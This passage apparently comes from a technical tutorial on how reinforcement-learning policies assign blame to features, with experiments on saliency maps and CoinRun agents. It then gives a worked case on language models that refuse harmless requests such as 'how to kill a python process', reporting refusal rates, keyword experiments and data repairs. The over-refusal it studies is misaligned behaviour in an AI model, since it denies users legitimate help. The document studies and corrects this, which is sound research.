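
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two entry rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.18 and 0.50,

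n = 7.84 × 0.3976 / 0.1024 = 30.4,

so about 31 trials for each policy are enough. The same number is enough to compare one policy's behaviour in safe passages with and without the light. Weak blame is much harder to detect. If the light only lowers the rate from 0.50 to 0.45, each condition needs about 1,560 trials.

More trials on one trained network measure that network more precisely, but a network from another training run on the same data may divide the blame differently. A claim about the training method therefore requires testing networks from several training runs.

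Testing a policy on two objects separately gives more information than making it choose between them. Langosco and colleagues, for example, had their agents choose between a yellow gem and a red line, which showed only that colour had more influence than shape. If a policy trained with penalties had to choose between a passage with lava and a passage with light, it would choose each half the time whether it blamed both equally or blamed neither.

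The tester also has to change one thing at a time. Switching off the lamp may darken the passage so much that the camera no longer picks up the lava. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) call interventions "fat-hand" when they unintentionally alter other relevant features. The tester could avoid this by covering the lamp and lighting the passage to the same brightness from elsewhere.

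### Avoidance or incompetence

An agent may fail to enter a safe lit passage because it has never encountered one and its network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar images. To check this, the tester can put other unfamiliar objects over safe floors. If the agent enters 18% of passages with a red lamp and 20% of those with a chair, redness and lamps explain little of its avoidance. If it enters 50% of passages with a chair and only 20% of those with a blue lamp, it has probably learned to avoid lamps in general.

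What the agent does instead is also informative. An agent that takes a longer route smoothly to the exit is avoiding the passage, while one that bumps into walls is lost. Langosco and colleagues make a similar distinction between agents that competently pursue the wrong goal and agents that have lost their competence. They propose a formal test, which compares two explanations of a path through a grid:

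1. An agent is heading for some square and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The test averages the probability of the path over all possible target squares and error rates.
2. A simple device is reacting only to the kind of cell in front of it. The test averages the probability of the path over all such devices.

A path counts as goal-directed if it is more probable for an agent seeking a destination than for a device, which has no goal. Paths to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. However, Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with hand-written rules, and they say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The test also covers only goals that are destinations, so it could mistake an agent that simply stops at red lights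 for a device.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses human players as another control. The study changed single elements of Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Most of the changes make the game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so a harder task is unlikely to explain a drop in score.

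They tested about 130 people on 15 games, with one change per game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. Average human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, although some of the increase may come from practice. The table shows typical scores before and after the change for three kinds of agent trained only on the original games. IMPALA is a policy gradient method designed to run on many machines at once.

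| Game and change | Deep Q-Network | Proximal Policy Optimization | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stays still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

The Pong result is the easiest to interpret. Only the opponent's movement changed, and people found the game easier, so the first two agents must have been using that movement to decide how to move. This agrees with the earlier experiment that made the opponent invisible.

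In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her child but also gets points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues say that agents prioritized fighting enemies over rescuing the child. Removing the monkeys therefore removed the agents' main source of points, so the drop in score shows which reward they had pursued, not that they had relied on a misleading cue.

In Breakout, changing the colour of the bricks made little difference, but changing the colours of the paddle and ball together left the agents barely able to play. The result doesn't show which of the two mattered. It may also have little to do with how the agents assigned credit. The Proximal Policy Optimization agents received the game in greyscale, so recolouring the ball changed its brightness, and the network may have failed to detect it. Human scores rule out that the game became harder, but not that the network failed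 to detect the ball.

Of these three games, only Pong also subtracts points, so the evidence mostly concerns positive reward.

### Comparing the policy with others that use fewer features

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, use other policies as the control instead of people. Their method looks for situations in which a policy does badly but another policy, trained without some of the features, does well. It has four steps:

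1. It finds critical states, where the policy's predicted future reward is higher than in any state one action away.
2. It trains a single network to act with different subsets of the features. In each episode, the program picks a subset at random, hides the other features, and tells the network which ones it can see.
3. In each critical state, it sets one feature to a new value, written do(f → v), and keeps the result only if the agent has rarely or never encountered it. With the threshold that Gajcin and Dusparic used, this means at most once in the recorded experience.
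4. It runs the original policy and the alternatives from the changed state for a few steps. If an alternative earns much more, the method flags the state.

In the lava example, suppose the program turns on the light in a safe passage. A policy that sees only lava earns more there than the policy that blames only the light, so the method could flag the passage. If the changed passage instead gave −1 whatever the agent did, every alternative policy would also earn −1, and the method would not flag it. The comparison therefore distinguishes a policy that blames the wrong feature from a task where no policy could do better.

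Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method in two simulated tasks that use both rewards and penalties. In the first, a taxi loses 1 point per step and gains points for picking up and delivering passengers. They added a description of the passenger that usually revealed the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so the policy had to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states and flagged 4 of them, one for each possible destination. In all 4, the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. The method flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter.

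In the second task, a car loses 10 points for crashing or running a red light. Gajcin and Dusparic trained a policy to copy the car in front and ignore the light. The method flagged the situation where the light is red but the car in front drives on. A feature can be spurious in only some states. Here, the policy still needed to know what the car in front was doing in other states to avoid hitting it.

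After Gajcin and Dusparic retrained both policies to use the suggested features in the flagged situations, the method flagged nothing. This is limited evidence for the method, because they had deliberately built the faults it found. They also tried only 4 of the 32 possible subsets of features in the taxi task and 3 of 64 in the traffic task, and they selected the problem areas by hand.

The method could also miss unnecessary avoidance because of how it chooses critical states. A policy that avoids red lights for no good reason will probably predict low reward near them, so those places won't be local peaks. To find this kind of mistake, a tester could instead start from situations where the policy almost always turns away.

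### How attribution maps work

These tests require someone to suspect a feature first. Attribution maps can suggest candidates by scoring each part of the input for its contribution to a chosen output h, such as the probability of entering. Applied to an image, they are often called saliency maps. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review the main methods:

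- The gradient ∂h/∂xᵢ gives the effect of a tiny change in feature i.
- Occlusion replaces feature i with a neutral value, such as a grey patch, and measures how much h changes.
- Integrated gradients work as they do for step credit, with a neutral input as the starting point.
- SARFA, designed for reinforcement learning, combines the fall Δp in the probability of the chosen action with a number K, which is 1 if the other actions keep their relative probabilities. The score is 2KΔp/(K + Δp), so it is high only if the feature matters specifically to that action.

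These methods can give very different scores for the same feature. For a lava policy with both weights at −4 in a passage with lava and a light, the light's contribution to the probability of entering is:

| Method | Score for the light |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.0013 |
| Occlusion | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from an empty passage | −0.25 |

The light alone keeps the agent out of almost every safe passage, but two of the three scores are close to 0 because the lava alone would also keep it out. A faint spot on a saliency map is therefore poor evidence that the policy ignores a feature, especially after heavy punishment. Measuring log-odds instead of probabilities would give −4 for both the gradient and occlusion in this simple policy, but large networks can also saturate in their internal layers.

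Chen and colleagues found that maps for Pac-Man could give high scores to food and ghosts so far away that the agent could not reach them for many steps. They propose checking a map by finding the action each feature supports most, counting these as votes with priority for nearby features, and comparing the result with the agent's action. Maps made by changing the input did best in this test on several Atari games.

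The test is more objective than judging a map by eye, but it would not show whether the policy is responding to the lava or the light. In training passages, a map that attributes the policy's choice only to the lava would predict "go round" just as well as one that attributes it only to the light.

### Editing a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers studying what a network's internal calculations represent used attribution maps to decide which parts of a network to remove. Their agent played CoinRun, a game that gives a reward only for reaching the coin. It was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a critic alongside the policy and uses the critic's prediction of future reward as a baseline.

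The researchers used integrated gradients to attribute the critic's prediction to a hidden layer instead of the image. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few hidden features, some of which responded to recognisable objects, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The maps also revealed mistakes. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's own blue-grey figure crouching against a mottled background, and the predicted chance of success fell from 94% to 85% for a single step.

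To check that the network really used these features, the researchers blinded it to them. If v is the direction that represents a feature in the hidden layer, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes everything along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They built P into the weights of the next layer, so the later layers no longer received that feature. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, according to the cause.

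| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent hit buzzsaws 34 times as often without making it worse at anything else. This is much stronger evidence than the map alone, because the edit tests what happens without the feature. But the edit produced only 39% of the increase in hits caused by making buzzsaws invisible, so the network had other ways to detect them. Repeating the procedure never made the agent more than about 50% blind to buzzsaws without damaging other abilities.

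If a policy wrongly avoids red lights, a similar edit could show whether a particular hidden feature contributes to the avoidance. If the policy still avoids them after the edit, the feature may still contribute, because other detectors could be enough to sustain the avoidance without it.

The labels on hidden features also need checking. People usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, so the name can leave out other things the feature commonly responds to. In this agent, the images that most activated one feature all contained buzzsaws, but the feature also often responded to platforms without them.

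### Varied training and readable features

The same researchers suspected that they could recognise these features only because the agent had trained on many different levels. To test this, they varied the number of training levels, training two agents at each of seven values. Two of the researchers rated how interpretable each agent's features were. The table shows average results for four of the seven values.

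| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

With only 100 levels, the critic seemed to have memorised how many steps were left, using irrelevant background objects. With 10,000 or more levels, most features responded consistently to objects in the game.

The ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Neither was told how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could partly guess it from the graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They called their hypothesis about variety "highly unproven".

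Even if the trend is real, interpretable features don't guarantee correct credit assignment. The agents that ignored the coin had also trained on varied levels. A network trained on many lava passages might develop one clear feature for lava and another for red lights, and still blame the wrong one.

### When the sign of a map is unreliable

Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the image affected their CoinRun agents' predicted reward by taking the gradient of the critic's prediction with respect to each pixel. Buzzsaws should get a negative score and coins a positive one, but they found the signs hard to understand because buzzsaws sometimes appeared to have a positive effect. They therefore used only the size of the scores. The wall at the end of the level scored at least as high as the coin, but the maps did not show whether the coin also mattered.

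Unexpected signs also appeared when researchers blinded the CoinRun agent, and they suspected correlated features. If a coin and a long wall always appear together in training, and the pair should raise the prediction by 2 percentage points, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same prediction in every training level.

Weights of +3 for lava and −4 for the light fit the lava passages in the same way. A map would give lava a positive score, which would be accurate for this network because it would predict a reward of +3 for unlit lava. An unexpected sign may therefore reflect a real fault in the network or an unreliable map. Testing the network on lava without the light would show which.

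Langosco and colleagues tested the coin this way. They compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, but predictions were much higher at the end of the level.

The critic's predictions can still differ from what the policy does. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was just in front of the wall, but the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. Predicting the agent's behavior from the critic alone would have given the wrong answer. For questions about avoidance, the relevant map is the one for the policy's action probabilities.

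### What saliency maps have failed to predict

Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three explanations on agents that had learned from game scores, by changing the game state and recalculating the maps.

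In Breakout, the maps highlighted the gap in the bricks that lets a ball reach the top rows, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, the gap became more salient in some positions and less in others. If the agent had a general concept of a gap, the gap's position should have made little difference.

In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent could use the score to tell how far along a familiar route it was. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, typically because it died early, so the display influenced its play. But the maps looked much the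 same under all four. The correlation between changes in salience and changes in reward was at most 0.274, so the maps couldn't be used to predict how the agent would respond to a changed score.

The third explanation was that the agent gave more weight to enemies as they came closer. But moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their salience.

These experiments covered two games and one training method, so they don't show that maps always fail. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to explore hypotheses, which then need other tests. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for using maps more systematically, and describes a study in which agents' maps came to resemble human gaze as the agents played better. A human-like map can still mislead. Blüml and colleagues point out that maps for Pong agents highlight the ball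 and both paddles, as a viewer would expect, although the agents depend on the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's position.

### An order for the tests

1. List the suspects. Maps can contribute to this list, but it should also include every feature that usually accompanied the penalty in training, even if the map hardly highlights it. At this stage no feature has been shown to matter.

2. Try the procedure on policies whose blame is known. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which traces failures of language-model agents to particular steps by changing a step and rerunning what follows, treats such a check as essential for any attribution method. For the lava passage, the designer can train one policy that sees only lava and another that sees only lights. If the test doesn't tell these two apart, its result for the real policy means nothing.

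3. Present all four combinations of the two features. If the policy avoids safe lit passages much more than safe unlit ones, the light itself reduces entry in that setting. If it avoids unlit lava but enters safe lit passages as often as unlit ones, it blames the lava there. If it avoids neither feature alone, it may blame the combination, or a third feature that appeared only in the punished passages.

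4. Add unfamiliar objects and check the agent's other skills. If it avoids a red lamp but not a chair, and still moves competently, general confusion becomes an unlikely explanation.

5. If the network is accessible, remove the hidden feature that seems responsible. A change in avoidance shows that the network uses the feature, and its size gives a lower limit on how much the avoidance depends on what that feature detects, provided that the agent's other abilities survive the edit.

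6. Repeat the third test in different rooms, at different brightness levels and with newly trained networks. If the light has the same effect across rooms, the designer can expect it in similar rooms. If it also appears across training runs, the cause probably lies in the data or the training method, and retraining in the same way is unlikely to remove it.

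## A worked case: language models that refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal is a language model's refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The word "kill" also appears in requests for help with murder, so it may have the same role as the red light over the lava. This is easier to test with a text request than with a camera image, because researchers can change one word and ask again.

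### The suspected correlation

Most of the evidence on over-refusal comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written answers. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and there is no reward or penalty. In the lava policy, this is like showing the agent a passage with lava and a light and training it to go round. If p is the probability of entering, the update is

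Δθ = α · ∇log(1 − p) = −α · p · (x1, x2).

At p = 0.5 and α = 1, both weights fall by 0.5, as they did after the first penalty for entering. The two methods differ in speed because the agent has to enter before it receives a penalty. At p = 0.9, the average change is −0.09 with the penalty and −0.9 with supervised training. But both methods change the weights in the same direction, so they divide the blame between the two features in the same way.

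Now let x1 stand for harmful intent and x2 for the word "kill". A request for help with killing a person has both features, and the question about the Python process has only the second. If the training data contains the first kind of request but not the second, training the model to refuse lowers both weights. Ordinary harmless requests do little to correct this because most of them don't contain "kill", just as the safe passages had no light.

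### Paired prompts

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, the first widely used test for this problem. They wrote 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds or where to buy a can of coke, that contain risky-sounding words. They then edited these slightly to produce 200 harmful questions for comparison, for example by replacing "a Python process" with "a person". Without the harmful questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

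The table shows how often models from 2023 refused. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. A partial refusal mixes a refusal with an answer.

| Model | Harmless, full refusal | Harmless, partial refusal | Harmful, full refusal | Harmful, partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
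| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 2.0% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models respond too strongly to certain words. They suggest that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training. They could not check this because the developers had not published the training data.

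Two of their results show that single words only partly explain the refusals. Removing the system prompt reduced Llama 2's full refusals of harmless questions from 38% to 14% without changing its weights, so testers have to keep the system prompt fixed when comparing models. Llama 2 also refused to explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, saying it could not help "whether in a video game or in real life". The answer mentioned the harmless context, so the model had not simply missed it.

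Over-refusal is still common in some recent models. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its hard subset contains those that strong models tend to refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, refused 89% of that subset. Because the subset is deliberately difficult, this figure is weak evidence of how often the model refuses ordinary requests.

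### Changing the word and keeping the meaning

The two questions in each XSTest pair share a risky word but differ in meaning. If a model refuses both, the change in meaning was not enough to make it answer, but this doesn't prove that the word caused the refusal. Testing that requires replacing the word while keeping the meaning the same.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita took harmless OR-Bench requests that a model had refused, replaced one word in each with a synonym that has no association with harm, and had the model answer ten times. Across eight open models, the refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. As a control, they replaced an unimportant word in the same way. This changed the rate by at most 2 points, and the confidence intervals all included 0.

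The control matters because the researchers had selected requests that the model refused, and some of those refusals might have disappeared by chance on a second attempt. If so, refusals would have dropped similarly in the control.

The researchers used the model's internal states to choose the word with the greatest expected influence in each request, so a typical word would matter less. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning. The experiment doesn't show where the sensitivity came from, because the researchers didn't vary the models' safety training.

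### Refusal triggers in the training data

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request after the harmful part is removed. One harmful request in the training data asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The phrase "Can you help me", making a video and endorsing a product are all harmless, but training pairs them with a refusal.

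Xue and colleagues extracted the triggers with GPT-4o in three steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful training request.
2. It rewrites the request so that these events remain and the harmful intent is gone.
3. It receives the rewritten request as an ordinary question. If it doesn't agree to help, the researchers repeat the extraction.

They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which had refused very little before. To see how close a request must be to a trigger for the model to refuse it, they had GPT-4o reword the triggers, keeping all the details, omitting one, or omitting several. The table shows how often the model refused these harmless requests. For the last column, the training loss weighted refusals by 0.2 and harmless examples by 0.8.

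| Harmless request | Before training | Trained only on refusals | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained only on refusals learned to refuse almost everything, so its results show little about triggers. For the model trained on the mixture, rewording a trigger hardly changed the refusal rate, but removing several of the trigger's details lowered it by 26 points. Much of the blame therefore seems to fall on the harmless subject matter of the training requests rather than their exact wording.

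Xue and colleagues also compared a trained model's internal representations of requests. They fine-tuned Llama 2 only on refusals, using a variant of supervised training, and then gave it everyday requests from the Koala collection. For each request, they took the hidden state (the list of numbers one layer passes to the next) at the last token and measured its cosine similarity to the triggers' hidden states. They averaged the similarity over the layers from the 15th onward and kept the 5 to 20 most similar triggers. Refused requests were closer to their nearest triggers than answered requests were.

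This is what we would expect if triggers cause over-refusal, but it has another possible explanation. The trained model also refuses most of the triggers, and its hidden state at the last token may already reflect whether it will refuse. Two unrelated requests could then look similar only because the model is about to refuse both. Measuring similarity in the model before safety training would avoid this problem.

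### Creating the correlation on purpose

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) created a correlation between a word and a refusal, then tested whether the model learned it. They divided each training refusal into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request.

The keyword experiment used supervised fine-tuning on the same 256 harmful requests to train five variants of the model, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each variant's training data, about 51 answers began with a refusal statement because their requests contained that variant's keyword. All other answers to harmful requests gave only the rationale. The test used 250 harmless requests, 50 for each keyword.

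The table shows how often the model answered harmless requests containing each word. The third column is the average of the four variants that attached the refusal statement to a different word.

| Word in the request | No refusal statements | Statement attached to another word | Statement attached to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
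| Steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

For every word, the variant that attached the refusal statement to it answered the fewest requests, averaging 11 points below the other four variants. The effect for a single word can be tiny. For "kill", the drop from 82% to 76% is only 3 requests out of 50. The pattern across all five words is more convincing, because if the variants' labels were random, all five would match their words in only 1 of 120 arrangements.

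The keyword experiment provides stronger evidence than a correlation found in a finished model. A finished model might often refuse harmless requests that contain "kill" because such requests are more ambiguous than others, or because it learned the association from ordinary text before its safety training. In the experiment, every variant started from the same model and was trained on the same harmful requests. The only planned difference was which answers began with a refusal statement, so for each word, the other four variants act as controls.

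The results for "money" show that the effect can spread between words. Attaching refusal statements to any of the other words cut the model's answer rate on harmless "money" requests from 60% to 42%. Treating the whole drop from 60% to 36% as an effect of the "money" keyword would therefore overstate the keyword's effect by a factor of four.

The experiment varied which words were paired with a refusal statement. In every variant, all five words appeared in harmful requests, and every training answer declined to help. The experiment shows that a model can learn to connect a particular word with refusing, but it doesn't measure how much of the over-refusal in commercial models has this cause.

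### Whether the model simply judges the request harmful

A different explanation is that a model forms some estimate of how harmful a request is and refuses if the estimate is too high. Over-refusal would then be an error of judgment about the whole request, and individual words would add little. If H is the model's estimate of harm and x is 1 when the word is present, the two explanations fit into one formula:

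log-odds of refusing = b₀ + b₁·H + b₂·x.

If refusal depends only on judged harm, b₂ is 0.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* that models can't effectively distinguish over-refused requests from malicious ones in their internal representations, which offers some support for this view. Xue also found that rewording a trigger barely changes the refusal rate, which suggests that the model responds to more than particular words.

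Replacing a word with a synonym and moving a refusal statement from one set of training answers to another both changed how often models refused harmless requests. Neither change affects the actual harm of a request, so these synonym and keyword experiments rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which words make no difference.

However, a word could affect refusal by raising the model's estimate of harm. Then H would be higher for "kill a Python process" than for "stop a Python process", and b₂ could be 0 even though the word caused the refusal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure the model's harm estimate independently and compare requests with the same estimate, with and without the word, which none of these experiments did.

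The synonym experiment also shows that a single word can explain only some of the refusals. Even in the most sensitive model, replacing the word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by only 28 percentage points on requests the model had previously refused. The remaining refusals may depend on the topic, other words or the model's estimate of harm.

### Repairing the training data

Xue and colleagues repaired over-refusal by training on the triggers as harmless requests, each paired with a helpful answer. This is the same remedy as adding safe passages with a red light. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a standard training dataset.

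The table shows both the benefit and the drawback. Koala contains everyday requests, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SorryBench and HEx-PHI contain harmful requests. A detector counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

| Training of the Llama 3 model | Koala refused | GSM8K refused | OR-Bench hard refused | SorryBench not refused | HEx-PHI not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
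| None | 5.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% | 84.6% |
| Supervised, with Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, with triggers | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with Alpaca | 6.7% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, with triggers | 4.4% | 0.0% | 57.1% | 25.3% | 9.7% |

Supervised training on the 248 matched examples reduced over-refusal much more than training on 90 times as many general instructions. After training on the general instructions, the model still refused most mathematics problems. But the model repaired with matched examples failed to refuse 8.0% of the harmful SorryBench requests, compared with 1.4% for the Alpaca version. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals of harmless requests below the level before training. Their results for plain supervised training don't support this, and the repaired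 model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench requests.

The examples have to match the triggers closely. When Xue and colleagues trained on versions with one detail dropped, the model refused 54.6% of Koala requests, almost as many as after training with Alpaca. It also refused all but 3.5% of the SorryBench requests. Loosely related examples may therefore do very little to reduce over-refusal.

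Kim and Kim removed the refusal statements and trained only on the rationales, instead of adding harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that four models answered after supervised training. The harmful requests come from a collection called MaliciousInstruct.

| Model | Harmless XSTest, statement and rationale | Harmless XSTest, rationale only | Harmful, statement and rationale | Harmful, rationale only |
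|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 75% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 68% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 65% | 2% | 3% |

With the statements removed, the models' answer rate rose by 24 to 32 percentage points on the harmless questions and by up to 6 points on the harmful ones. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, the change ranged from a 1-point decrease to a 3-point increase. When GPT-5.1 classified the answers instead of Llama 3.3, the answer rate on harmful requests changed by at most 3 points, and not always upward.

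A rationale works better if it names the act. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" gives the model more information than "this kind of behaviour is illegal". With rationales that name the act, Llama answered 80% of the harmless XSTest questions and 5% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, while Mistral answered 83% and 8%.

The refusal statement does harm partly because it is always the same. When Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every rationale, Llama's score on the harmless questions fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase is unrelated to safety, but it lowered the score almost as much as a refusal statement did. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the score from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening probably lets the model commit to refusing in its first few tokens, based on whatever superficial features predict that opening.

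Length does not explain the benefit of rationales. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a refusal statement. Models trained with these shortened rationales still answered many more harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements alone.

A policy can also pick up this misleading pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Kim and Kim placed five example conversations in the prompt of an untuned Llama model, two of them about harmful requests. When those two examples gave only a rationale, the model answered 81% of the harmless XSTest requests and 6% of the harmful MaliciousInstruct requests. When they began with a refusal statement, it answered 52% and 3%.

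Another kind of repair changes how the model selects each token, without changing the data or the weights. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) finds that when a model wrongly refuses, tokens that would begin a proper answer are still among its likely options. Its method makes refusal tokens more or less likely depending on the request. On average over five benchmarks, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. However, the method has to run every time the model writes an answer.

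### Over-refusal from reinforcement learning

In the table for Llama 3, the reinforcement learning runs are closer to training with penalties. Xue and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization with a fixed rule that checks whether an answer is harmful. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the refusal rate on hard OR-Bench requests rose from 16.8% to 98.5%, so rewarding a model for avoiding harmful answers can produce severe over-refusal.

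The over-refusal was narrower than after supervised training. The model still answered mathematics problems, and its refusals of everyday requests rose by less than 2 points. One possible reason is that this training also penalized departures from the original model, which supervised training did not.

Repairing the reinforcement learning model with triggers reduced its refusals of hard OR-Bench requests by 41 points, about as much as in the supervised model, but it also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The share of SorryBench requests it failed to refuse rose by 17 points, compared with 7 in the supervised model. On HEx-PHI, the number it failed to refuse rose from 1 to 32 out of 330.

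Xue and colleagues do not report their reward values, so we can't tell whether harmful answers received a negative reward. As in the lava passage, the sign of the reward would not matter on average if the model could only answer or refuse, but a real model can also give a safe partial answer or redirect the user.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small reasoning model with GRPO on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Answers to harmful requests received a safety score between 0 and 1, and answers to harmless ones received a helpfulness score, partly to prevent the model from learning to refuse everything. No reward was negative, but under GRPO a safety score below the group's average still works as a penalty.

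They compared this with SEAR, a method that adds a reward for considering harmful interpretations of a request during reasoning. The reasoning tokens and the answer tokens receive separate advantages. Considering several interpretations should help the model tell a harmless request from a harmful one before it answers.

Kim and Kumar combined safety under attack and compliance with harmless requests into one score by taking their quadratic mean. GRPO with a safety reward for the whole text scored 0.892. Adding a reasoning reward but giving every token the same total raised the score to 0.910, and separating the two rewards raised it to 0.930. Assigning credit to steps more accurately therefore seems to improve the balance between safety and compliance.

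The combined score alone is a poor measure of over-refusal. A model that refuses every request has a safety of 1 and a compliance of 0, so it scores √(1/2) = 0.71. The same rise in the score can come from either safety or compliance, so a designer needs to see both.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of penalties. That would require training copies of a model with and without the negative advantages for harmful answers, then comparing how often they refuse harmless requests. Deng, Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison for mathematics. The evidence that ties refusal to particular words still comes from supervised training.

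### Checking the repaired model

Refusals are harder to count correctly after a repair, because the repair can change how the model refuses. A model trained only on rationales declines without saying "Sorry" or "I cannot". A detector that looks for those phrases would count many of the model's refusals as answers, which would make the model look more helpful and less safe than it is.

Kim and Kim used a language model as the judge, but the result depended on its instructions. When the judge was told to count an answer as compliant even if it only offered vague alternatives, it found that the repaired Llama model answered 81% of the harmless XSTest questions. Stricter instructions gave 71%, and human judges gave 74%. Comparisons before and after a repair should therefore use the same judge and instructions, and people should check a sample of the judgments.

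The check also needs new words and topics. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing XSTest does not show that a model is free of over-refusal, although failing it reveals a specific weakness. Its questions have been public since 2023, so a developer may have trained on them. For a repair based on triggers, the most useful new requests are harmless ones that resemble harmful training requests the developer left out of the repair.

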